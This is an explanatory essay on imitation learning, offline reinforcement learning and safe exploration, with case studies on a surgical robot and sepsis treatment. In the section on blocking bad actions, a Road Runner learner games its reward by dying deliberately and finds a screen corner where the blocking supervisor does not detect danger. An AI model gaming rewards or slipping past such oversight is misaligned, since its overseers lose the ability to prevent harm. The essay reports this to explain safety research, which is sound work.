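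The extra loss is then roughly u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the robot itself meets, and u is the largest loss one mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the operator could always recover from a stumble with a loss of three steps, the robot would lose at most about 3 × 200 × 0.001 = 0.6 steps per descent. But if a mistake can end the descent, u may be as high as 200, which returns the bound to T²ε = 40. Corrections therefore help with errors that someone could recover from, but are not guaranteed to help with irreversible ones.

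DAgger also doesn't quite learn from records alone, because the robot has to make mistakes as it learns. Ross and colleagues let their programs make them in two video games, Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros. A robot learning on a real staircase would need someone to catch it, or would have to ask a mentor before acting.

### What later theory revised

Two later results qualify the usual lesson drawn from this work for about a decade, that pure copying is bad at long tasks and that corrections fix this. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that in the worst case, a learner that can ask the expert questions does no better than one that copies from fixed records. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) then showed that copying often avoids the squared growth in error without any corrections.

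The argument is easiest to follow when the operator always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose one of a million candidate policies matches the operator exactly. A candidate that would depart from the operator somewhere in 1% of descents has a 0.99ⁿ chance of agreeing with all n recorded descents. After 10,000 recorded descents, every such candidate has almost certainly disagreed with at least one of them. With 95% confidence, any candidate that still fits the logs departs from the operator in at most 0.17% of descents, since ln(20 × 1,000,000)/10,000 is about 0.0017. Even if every step of those descents went wrong, the robot would lose about 0.34 steps on average, and doubling the length of the staircase would double that figure instead of quadrupling it.

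Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct for a given error rate per step. But a longer recorded run contains more decisions to learn from, so the same number of runs produces a lower error rate per step. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the learner's regret, or how far it fell short of the expert, did not grow with task length when they held the total possible reward fixed.

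This favorable result depends on assumptions that real demonstrations often violate. One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly, and the same rule must apply throughout the task. If the expert acts partly at random, squared growth can return, although it may not if mistakes are easy to recover from. Human operators vary in how they act, and they react to things the robot's cameras miss. Foster and colleagues think corrections probably help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to describe.

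### A surgical robot that learned from staged mistakes

In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a surgical robot from Johns Hopkins University learned part of a keyhole gallbladder removal from good demonstrations. Surgeons normally control this type of robot by hand. In this part of the operation, the surgeon clips the duct and the artery and then cuts them. After training, the robot completed the clipping and cutting on eight out of eight pig gallbladders it had never seen.

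*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consists of more than 18,000 short demonstrations, about 20 hours in total, on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident gave the demonstrations. They divided the work into 17 tasks and repeated each one many times on the same organ, using clips that didn't lock and cutting motions that didn't fully close the scissors. They made the real cut only in the last repetition.

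The assistants also recorded recoveries by deliberately putting an instrument in the wrong place, as if the robot had missed its grip, and then showing how to get back on course. An expert's normal logs lack these examples, and staging them means the robot doesn't have to make the mistake first. One network processes the video and selects the next instruction, either a task such as placing a clip or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. Another network turns the instruction into movement.

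The corrections were probably essential. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the first network chose the right next step 97% of the time. If one wrong choice in the 17 tasks had made the operation fail, the robot would have finished about 60% of operations (0.97¹⁷), and the chance of eight successes in a row would have been under 2%. Videos on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page show the robot missing a grip and trying again, and starting to clip both tubes before correcting itself to clip one.

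The researchers refined the instruction network with corrections while the robot worked, so this was not purely learning from records either. Eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%. The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, and the pig organs it operated on didn't bleed or move with breathing.

A more worrying gap in the data is that Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs for abnormal anatomy, such as the artery crossing the duct. That made sense for a first experiment, but surgeons injure bile ducts mostly when they misread the anatomy, so a surgical robot would most need to learn from organs like the ones excluded.

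### Why untried actions look too good

Offline RL tends to overrate actions that nobody in the record took, such as taking the stairs two at a time, because of how it estimates their value. A standard way to do this uses the equation

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the situation that follows. The last term uses the highest estimate among the actions available in s′.

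Taking that maximum causes the problem because it favors overestimates, as training in a flawed simulator does. If ten actions are all really worth 5 points and each estimate is typically off by about 2, the highest estimate will be about 8. The algorithm then counts the next step as worth 8 points, so it overrates the action that leads there, and then the action before that. Many logged examples of an action would bring its estimate closer to the true value, but the logs contain no examples of an untried action.

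The usual remedy is pessimism, which means ranking actions by a cautious estimate instead of the most likely one. In a simple version, the algorithm subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows:

cautious value = average result − c/√n

Suppose c is 4. If walking fast averaged 8.5 points over 400 examples, its cautious value is 8.3. If taking two stairs at a time averaged 9.5 over four examples, its cautious value is 7.5, so the robot walks. The record has no examples of sliding down the banister, so the robot doesn't consider it. Algorithms that use large neural networks can't count examples so easily, because no two camera images are identical. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead lowers its estimates for actions unlike those in the record.

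A pessimistic learner can still combine the best parts of different recorded descents, but it will never find out whether taking two stairs at a time is better.

### Putting a number on coverage

How good a policy one can learn from a record therefore depends on what is in it as well as on its size. As *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) notes, guarantees for offline RL generally depend on some measure of coverage. A common one is the *coverage coefficient*:

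C = the largest value of (how often the wanted policy takes an action in a situation) ÷ (how often the record contains it)

If rewards run from 0 to 1, the error with n records is about √(C/n), leaving out constants. Suppose there is a single decision, and the best policy always chooses an action that appears in 1% of 10,000 records. Then C is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, and the error is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1. Only 100 records show that action, and the average of 100 results is typically off by about 0.1. Halving the error takes four times as many records. If nobody ever took the action, C is infinite, and no number of records gives a bound on the error.

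Long tasks make coverage much worse. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each, and the records come from people choosing at random. Any particular sequence of choices has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of appearing in any one record. Someone with 10,000 records who wants to know how well that sequence works will probably not find a single example.

A learner can avoid this problem by combining parts of different logs, provided the description of the situation at each step includes everything relevant to what comes next, so that how the robot got there doesn't matter. The learner then needs examples of each choice rather than of the whole sequence, and if the logged choices were random, each makes up half of the examples at its step. The logs must also include runs that reached the later steps.

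### Tasks that no record can teach cheaply

*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao et al., 2021) proves how badly learning from records can fail when the recorded attempts don't reach the situations a learner needs to see. For example, a building might have 20 landings, each with two doors, one of which ends the attempt. If the recorded attempts pick doors at random, only about one in a million will get through all 20 landings. A learner choosing its own doors needs at most 21 attempts, because each failure reveals one wrong door, and it can return to that landing on the next attempt and take the other door.

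Their general result concerns a task with S situations, A actions and H steps. Even with the best logging policy that someone could pick in advance, the number of recorded attempts needed to get within ε of the best policy is on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) ÷ ε²

The bound depends on the assumption that whoever designs the logging knows nothing about which doors are right. It doesn't apply to records of competent people, who have already found the right doors. It also doesn't apply to very short tasks. Xiao and colleagues note that for a single decision, passive records are about as useful as active trials.

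In real tasks, a learner usually has to generalize from the situations in the record to similar ones. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) shows that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even when the value of every policy is an exact weighted sum of known features, such as the slope of a step and the weight of a parcel, and the record covers every combination of features reasonably well. Under the same assumptions, a moderate amount of data is enough to learn a one-step task.

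This is because the algorithm calculates values backward from the end, and each step can magnify the error from the step after it. If the error grows by half at every step, it grows about 3,300 times over 20 steps. Errors shrink only with the square root of the amount of data, so cancelling that growth would take about 11 million times as many records. The problem goes away if the new policy stays close enough to what the record shows, or if the features satisfy much stronger conditions.

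Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* without relying on weighted sums. Good coverage is not enough, even with a model that can represent the true values. They trace the difficulty to "over-coverage", in which the record includes situations that the robot would rarely or never reach from a normal start. This extra data can hide which of two explanations of the world is right. Stronger assumptions remove this barrier too, for instance that the model can also represent every intermediate result of the calculation, but such an assumption is hard to check for a real robot.

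All three results concern the hardest tasks that fit their assumptions, and navigating a staircase is probably not one of them. But they do show that there is no general guarantee that records, however many, will make up for a lack of trials.

### Practice after thousands of hours of demonstrations

A clean test of whether robots just need far more demonstrations would be to train the same robot on larger and larger sets and see whether its failures on long tasks disappear. The nearest recent evidence comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, whose robots started with a huge set of demonstrations and then practiced. The researchers include Sergey Levine, who helped make the case for offline RL in 2020.

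In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a general model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used a form of offline RL to train it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and then trained it on demonstrations of each task. A two-armed robot then practiced in the real world. People marked each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes took over to correct the robot.

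The robot learns from these attempts with the help of a separate network that predicts how many more steps it needs to finish. The system labels an action good if it improves this forecast by enough, and bad otherwise. It also labels every human correction good. The robot trains on all the labeled data, and at work its instructions include the "good" label. This lets it learn from failed attempts without copying them.

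Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots practiced with no human corrections, making 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and successes per hour rose by about 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up from a starting position in which it often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

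Box assembly took more practice. Each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round but ended at about twice the original level. After training, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Even after tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the robot had a good deal to learn from practice. More demonstrations might have taught it the same things, since the researchers didn't compare practice with an equal amount of extra demonstration. But more data doesn't fully explain the improvement, because two other learning methods given the same practice data struggled to improve on the robot's performance before practice.

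The practice also relied on people to label attempts, intervene and reset the scene. Failed attempts were acceptable because they only spilled coffee or crumpled a box. A hospital can't let a program fail 600 times to find out which treatments work, so learning from records alone would be most valuable in medicine.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Some patients go into septic shock, meaning their blood pressure drops dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood, but too much can also cause harm. Doctors disagree about the best doses, and hospitals have recorded what happened to many thousands of patients, so choosing doses looks like an ideal problem for offline RL.

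In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published a system called the AI Clinician. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it works. The system learned which doses of fluid and vasopressor tended to lead to survival from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, which the researchers divided into four-hour blocks. In each block, it assigned the patient to one of 750 states, based on measurements such as blood pressure, and suggested a dose of each.

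The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, survival rates were lower the further patients' actual doses were from the AI Clinician's recommendations.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a useless policy could also produce it. Doctors tend to give extreme doses to very sick patients. If a policy recommended moderate doses for everyone, its advice would be far from what the sickest patients received and close to what the healthiest received. Survival would then fall with distance from the policy's advice, even if the doses had no effect on survival.

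### Judging a policy from records

The general problem is that some causes are missing from the records. A doctor at the bedside may give more of a drug because a patient's skin is cold and blotchy. If the record doesn't mention the skin, an algorithm can't distinguish this patient from an otherwise similar one who received less of the drug.

Suppose 100 patients look identical in the record, but 50 of them are really much sicker. The drug helps everyone. In the sicker group it cuts the death rate from 50% to 40%, and in the other from 15% to 10%. Doctors give it to 40 of the sicker patients and 10 of the others:

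| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 16 of 40 die | 5 of 10 die |
| Other patients | 1 of 10 dies | 6 of 40 die |
| All patients | 17 of 50 die (34%) | 11 of 50 die (22%) |

An algorithm given only the bottom row will infer that the drug kills people, and data from a million more patients would only strengthen that result.

Another difficulty is that few patients in the record received the treatment that the new policy recommends. Three days of care contain 18 four-hour blocks. If doctors' choices matched the policy three times out of four, and each match was independent of the others, all 18 choices would match for only about 0.6% of patients, or about 96 of the AI Clinician's 17,083. If the choices matched half the time, there would probably be no such patients.

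Analysts weight patients to get more information from partial matches. If doctors chose a dose 10% of the time and the new policy would always choose it, each patient who got it counts as ten. After three such decisions in a row, a patient who matched the policy every time counts as 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The estimate may then depend on whether a handful of heavily weighted patients happened to survive. Analysts can instead build a statistical model of how patients respond and test the policy on that, but the model is a simulator made from the same records and is missing the same hidden causes.

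Omer Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, warned of both problems in 2019. Researchers can at least check for plainly dangerous advice without estimating survival. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues tested the AI Clinician against four hazards they had defined in advance. Such a check can catch a dangerous dose, but it can't show that more patients would live.

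### When to start vasopressin

OVISS, a newer study published by Kalimouttou and colleagues in 2025, is more convincing because it addresses a narrower question. Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine first and may then add another, vasopressin. OVISS used RL to learn when to add vasopressin, and covered 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. Since the main decision is when to start one drug, there are far fewer combinations than with repeated doses of two drugs, and many more patients received treatment that matches the policy.

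Lesnick's summary for JournalFeed reports that the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. The model also recommended starting it earlier than doctors did, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 rather than 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendations had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (confidence interval 9% to 27%). HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that starting even earlier than the model suggested was associated with worse outcomes, so the model had not simply learned that sooner is better.

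Randomized trials give reason for doubt. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study, points out that earlier trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. *ABC'S of AI* cites a pooled estimate for vasopressin and similar drugs of 0.95 times the usual risk of death, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04. If 35% of patients would otherwise die, the trials suggest that the drug would lower this to about 33%, with an interval from 30% to 36%. The OVISS figure implies a fall to about 30%, at the edge of that range.

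Both could be right, because the trials didn't give vasopressin at the times the model would have chosen. *ABC'S of AI* notes that some later analyses of the trial data also suggest timing matters. But unrecorded differences between patients could also explain the result. Doctors often add vasopressin late because a patient is getting worse despite norepinephrine, so patients who start it late would do badly regardless of the drug's effect. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, which discusses another study of timing, concludes that the severity of the shock affects outcomes more than any time cutoff does. The OVISS researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but they couldn't adjust for those missing from the records.

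The intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that "OVISS does not tell us that reinforcement learning is better" than clinicians at these decisions. That seems right. The study found a promising treatment rule, but finding out whether the rule saves lives requires a live trial.

### Trials under way

One large trial, VASSPR, tests part of the idea. Hospitals start vasopressin either early, when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, or late, at 0.4, according to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial. They switch between the two strategies in random order, and doctors can depart from them if a patient needs something else. FDAAA TrialsTracker lists July 2026 as the completion date and July 2027 as the deadline for reporting results. The Cleveland Clinic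 is also recruiting 300 patients for a pilot trial comparing early with standard use, according to Decentrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

These trials assign early treatment at random, so hidden causes can't produce a false benefit. But both compare fixed strategies rather than testing the learned policy. If early treatment works better, that will support the model's general advice to start sooner, though it won't show that the model can choose the right time for a particular patient. Trials that use learned policies remain uncommon. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

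### Doctors with an imperfect adviser

Hospitals would probably use such a policy to advise doctors, at least at first. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. On the records of 6,928 sepsis patients, their AI system's recommendations improved on the doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases, where patients had other illnesses or conflicting signs. Poor coverage could be one reason, since complex cases vary widely and there are few examples of each kind. But the comparison itself comes from records, so hidden causes may have affected it.

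The researchers then gave 228 American critical care doctors six complex cases with advice from the system. Doctors who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Always following the advice would have led them to the best treatment in only 31.8%, so they often recognized bad advice and overrode it.

That makes the adviser safer, but it may also limit what the adviser can add. Offline RL is worth using in medicine only if it finds treatments better than the usual ones, and those will look unusual to doctors. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a study of doctors in a mock intensive care unit, calls this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". The study had to define unsafe advice as advice that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, because nobody knows the correct dose for a given patient. Doctors who reject everything that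 looks wrong by that standard will avoid the policy's worst mistakes but will also miss any better treatments it has found.

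## Exploring in the real world without serious error

If the best dose of a drug is one that no doctor has given, someone eventually has to try it on a patient. Any learner that goes beyond its simulator or its records faces the same problem, and its first try may cause harm.

In a puzzle called Heaven or Hell, an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One brings high reward forever, the other brings low reward forever, and the agent can't change its mind afterward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the puzzle to show that such an agent can only guess, however clever its algorithm, because nothing it can observe beforehand tells the two actions apart. Research on *safe exploration*, which means learning by acting while keeping serious harm below a set limit, therefore always starts from an extra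 assumption or outside help.

The help has to be very good, because small risks add up. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each step, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 95%, the risk at each step would have to be about one in 20,000. Over a million steps, it would have to be about one in 20 million.

### Agents that try everything

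Most of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that a learner can make up for any mistake. *Learning When Not to Learn* describes the usual ways of assuming this. Rewards may be bounded, so that no single error loses much reward. The agent may return to the start after each attempt, as in a video game, or it may always be able to get from any situation to any other. An algorithm can then safely try everything, because early losses become negligible when averaged over a long enough time. If a learner loses 1,000 points in its first hour and plays perfectly for the next million hours, its average loss is only about 0.001 points an hour. This argument fails for a robot that destroys itself in the first hour, because it has no later hours in which to make up the loss.

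Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that lack this protection and are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. In a world where no course of action brings near-perfect reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose all further opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose most of its freedom of action before it could no longer destroy itself.

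The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after 50 attempts. The 51st might have brought the highest possible reward forever, and the agent couldn't rule this out because such a world would have looked exactly the same up to then. An agent with this guarantee therefore can't stop at 50 attempts, or at any other number. Now suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. Its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and that chance falls toward zero as the attempts continue.

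The guarantee that causes this is weak. It requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no agent could do better from there.

An agent can avoid this by accepting that it may never find the best policy. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions, A and B. A always gives half a point. B either gives nothing until some unknown time and one point from then on, or never gives anything. At the start, B is worth trying. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that B will ever give a point has fallen to 1 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46 points on average, compared with 0.5 for staying with A, so the agent stops exploring.

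### A budget for harm

If designers can tell the agent exactly which actions are forbidden, it has nothing dangerous left to learn. More often they can measure harm but don't know in advance which actions cause it. They can then score harm separately from reward and give the agent a budget:

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the average total reward of policy π, J_c(π) is its average total cost, and d is the most cost the designers will accept. Theorists call this a constrained Markov decision process.

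Separating the two numbers prevents the agent from accepting more harm in exchange for more reward. If the delivery robot's designers raised its reward for a fast delivery from 10 points to 30, a fast descent would average 0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.7 points, compared with 8 for a slow one, and the robot would accept one fall in every hundred descents. A separate budget of one fall in 10,000 would rule out the fast descent, however large the reward for speed.

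To explore safely, an agent has to stay within the budget throughout training. If πₙ is the policy it uses in round n, then J_c(πₙ) ≤ d must hold for every n. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for constrained problems meet the budget only once they have finished learning. The common primal-dual method, for example, maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and raises λ only after the agent has gone over the budget and done too much harm. Another popular method, CRPO, increases reward until the cost exceeds the budget, then reduces the cost.

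A budget also limits only the average. A robot with a budget of 0.01 falls per descent may fall once in every hundred descents and still count as safe.

### Growing a region known to be safe

An agent can sometimes learn that an action is safe without trying it, if it knows that safety changes gradually. Imagine a Mars rover that scores the ground for safety and must stay on ground that scores at least 5. It knows the score never changes by more than half a point per meter. If it measures 8 where it stands, everything within (8 − 5)/0.5 = 6 meters must be safe. If its measurement could be a point too high, it has to assume 7, and the distance shrinks to 4 meters. The rover can drive to the edge of this circle, measure again, and extend the safe region from there.

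The rover also has to be able to get back. A crater may have a safe floor but walls too steep to climb. The algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) therefore adds a place to the safe region only if the rover can reach it from the region and return. On data from real Martian terrain, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe places as an earlier method, in a fraction of the computing time, and never entered an unsafe one.

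The test assumed that the rover can predict exactly where each move will take it, but a real rover on loose sand can't. The assumed limit on how quickly safety changes also has to be correct. At the edge of a cliff, the safety score drops much faster than half a point per meter, so the calculation would label points past the edge as safe.

A driver must avoid situations in which a crash can no longer be prevented, such as traveling at 100 kilometers an hour toward a wall 10 meters away. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, restrict the agent to a *feasible zone*, a set of situations and actions from which it can stay safe indefinitely. The agent can collect data only inside the zone, and it can enlarge the zone only when the data make its model of the world more accurate. They prove that the zone can't grow unless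 data from inside it provide information about what lies outside, which is why nearly all such methods assume some kind of smoothness.

Their algorithm alternates between improving the model and enlarging the zone until neither can go further. On classic control tasks, it took only a few rounds to finish, without violating any constraints. But the agent may stop while some safe actions are still outside the zone, because it has no safe way to learn about them. Vignola and colleagues find a similar limitation for policies. A robot may have a safe walk and a safe run, but if every gait in between makes it fall, an agent that changes its gait gradually and safely will never discover the run.

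### Doing nothing when unsure

Some agents can decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, an agent meets a new situation in each round and either commits to following a policy it already has or abstains. Abstaining always scores 0, while committing scores at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well in familiar situations, and its score changes by at most L points per unit of distance from them. When the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had committed.

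The paper proves that an agent that commits in its first round regardless of the situation can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the distance from familiar situations is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If committing loses about a point per unit of distance, the average loss is also infinite. Real distances have a finite average, but a few very strange situations can still account for most of the expected harm.

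But caution can't always solve the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and every situation is 1,000 units from anything familiar. In one possible world, committing scores 1 point every time, and in another, equally likely, it loses 999. An agent that commits even once has an expected loss of at least 999/2, or about 500 points, because it may be in the bad world. An agent that never commits gives up 1,000 points in the good world, which is also 500 on average. The general theorem is that when every situation is this unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its regret per round will shrink as the run gets longer.

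Between these extremes, the paper offers an algorithm that draws a boundary around the familiar situations and always abstains beyond it. For a run of T rounds, the boundary lies at distance ln T, or about 14 for a million rounds. Inside, the algorithm divides the situations into small cells and commits in each cell until the results show that committing there is harmful. It therefore makes mistakes, but only where a single mistake can't do too much harm. If the situations keep coming from the same source, the average regret per round falls toward zero.

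The guarantee assumes that a long enough run can absorb any loss. A loss of 1,000 points ruins a run of 1,000 rounds but hardly matters in a run of a billion. This assumption fails for a patient's death, which later successes can't offset.

It also needs an action that is always safe. A delivery robot can usually stand still, but a pilot can't stop in midair, and a surgeon can't walk away halfway through an operation. Withholding a drug from a patient in septic shock may be fatal.

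### Asking a mentor

A mentor can guide the agent in situations it has never met, as a training captain does on a pilot's first airline flights or a specialist does in a Waymo test car. But mentors are expensive, so the agent should need them less and less.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) asked when an agent that can consult a mentor can explore without serious error. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of avoiding it over the whole run is the product of these chances. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus its own. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

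They assume that similar situations call for similar actions. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in situation x, and let m(x) be what the mentor would do there. Then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

If the mentor has shown the agent what to do on one staircase, doing the same on a slightly steeper one adds only a little risk. Without an assumption like this, any departure from the mentor could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that this is impossible even for some fairly simple sets of rules.

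The assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose a line is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action and no pattern from one to the next. The agent takes a million steps at random points along the line and asks 100 questions. It has to guess in the at least 9,900 sections where it asks no question, and it guesses wrong about 495,000 times. If L is 1, each wrong guess adds an average risk of only about one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about four in a million. The mentor would have survived for certain. The general theorem is that if the share of steps with a question falls to zero, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, which means near-certain catastrophe.

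The agent can do much better if the mentor's rule has a pattern. Suppose the mentor walks slowly whenever the friction is below some cutoff. The agent can locate the cutoff closely by asking a few questions near it. Learning theorists measure the complexity of a set of possible rules by its *VC dimension* or its *Littlestone dimension*. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the agent can learn the rule. A finite VC dimension is also enough, as long as the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places.

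The algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules and, at random steps, asks the mentor questions to find out which rules match the mentor's behavior. Otherwise it follows one of the better candidates. Before it acts, it checks whether the mentor has ever chosen that action in a similar situation, and asks the mentor if not. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the check limits the harm from each one. As the run gets longer, the total extra risk and the share of steps with a question both fall to zero. Because the total risk falls, not just the average per step, the small risks no longer add up to a disaster. Some robots already use a rougher version of the check. *UniIntervene++* describes an earlier method, ThriftyDAgger, that uses novelty and risk to decide when a person should take over.

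This agent only tries to avoid catastrophe, and the theory compares it with the mentor in the situations the agent reaches. If the agent reaches a dead end, it is compared with a mentor in the same dead end. In a 2025 paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues use a stricter comparison, in which the agent and the mentor start in the same place and then act separately. Some moves are irreversible, nobody resets the agent, and it must also earn reward. They prove that the agent's average regret and its rate of questions can both fall to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

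Cohen and colleagues also designed Mentee, an agent that learns from a mentor. It hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated world with a weak mentor, it did better than the mentor. But the ideal version weighs every world a computer could simulate, so nobody can run it exactly.

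In the work on avoiding catastrophe, a good result still depends on a good mentor. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each step, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly will get through 1,000 steps without disaster only 37% of the time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if nobody can find a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task. It is hard to see who could mentor the superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

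### Blocking bad actions

A supervisor who blocks bad actions doesn't need to know the best one. In their 2017 experiments, Saunders and colleagues used catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment without playing the game well. In Pong, for example, the catastrophe was the paddle going near the bottom of the screen, and the supervisor only had to move it up.

Two of the researchers supervised the program for the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down so they could keep up. A second program then took over the blocking. Unsupervised learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games, while supervised learners caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where a bird has to avoid a coyote, supervision reduced deaths on the first level from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

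Punishing the learner without blocking it didn't work as well. The learner came to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them entirely, apparently because it forgot how bad they were once it had avoided them for a while. Even after a learner had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%.

The Road Runner learner could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the easy first level. An early version of the blocking program prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found that it could wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the program didn't detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

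They estimated the human time needed as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

Catastrophes here include attempts that the supervisor blocks. In Pong, collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours of supervision, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per catastrophe. Once the learner had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching. So a safer learner makes it harder to train the program meant to replace the supervisor.

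Cohen and colleagues have another objection to blocking. A supervisor might never take some dangerous series of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but still fail to recognize the danger when a machine starts it. An agent that asks what the supervisor would do avoids this problem.

### Race cars and tires

Recent algorithms combine several of these ideas. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a harm budget and a cautious policy to fall back on, which it has learned from a simulator or from records. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent try a bolder action only if

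cost so far + worst-case cost of this action and then falling back < d

If the budget is 5 and the agent has used 2, it may try an action whose worst case is 2.5 but not one whose worst case is 3.5. As it collects data, its worst-case estimates become less pessimistic and it can try more. The bolder policy trains in a model built from real runs. A simulated run ends as soon as the agent would have had to fall back on the cautious policy, and the bolder policy receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have collected from that point. The bolder policy therefore gains only by finding something better that fits within the budget.

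The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those the cautious policy had trained in, and it stayed within the limit throughout training on all five. They also trained a small remote-controlled race car to drive around three tires to a goal, starting from a policy learned in a simulator. Over five training runs, the car's average reward roughly doubled, and on average it stayed within the limit.

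Vignola and colleagues, from the same university, replace the single worst case with many plausible models of the world. The agent may use a policy only if it stays within the safety limit in all of them, with some margin. In two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within the limit in all five training runs per task, while a version that used only the average of the models exceeded it in both tasks. On the race car, the method improved on the starting policy and stayed within the limit in three training runs, while using only the average estimate led to higher safety penalties.

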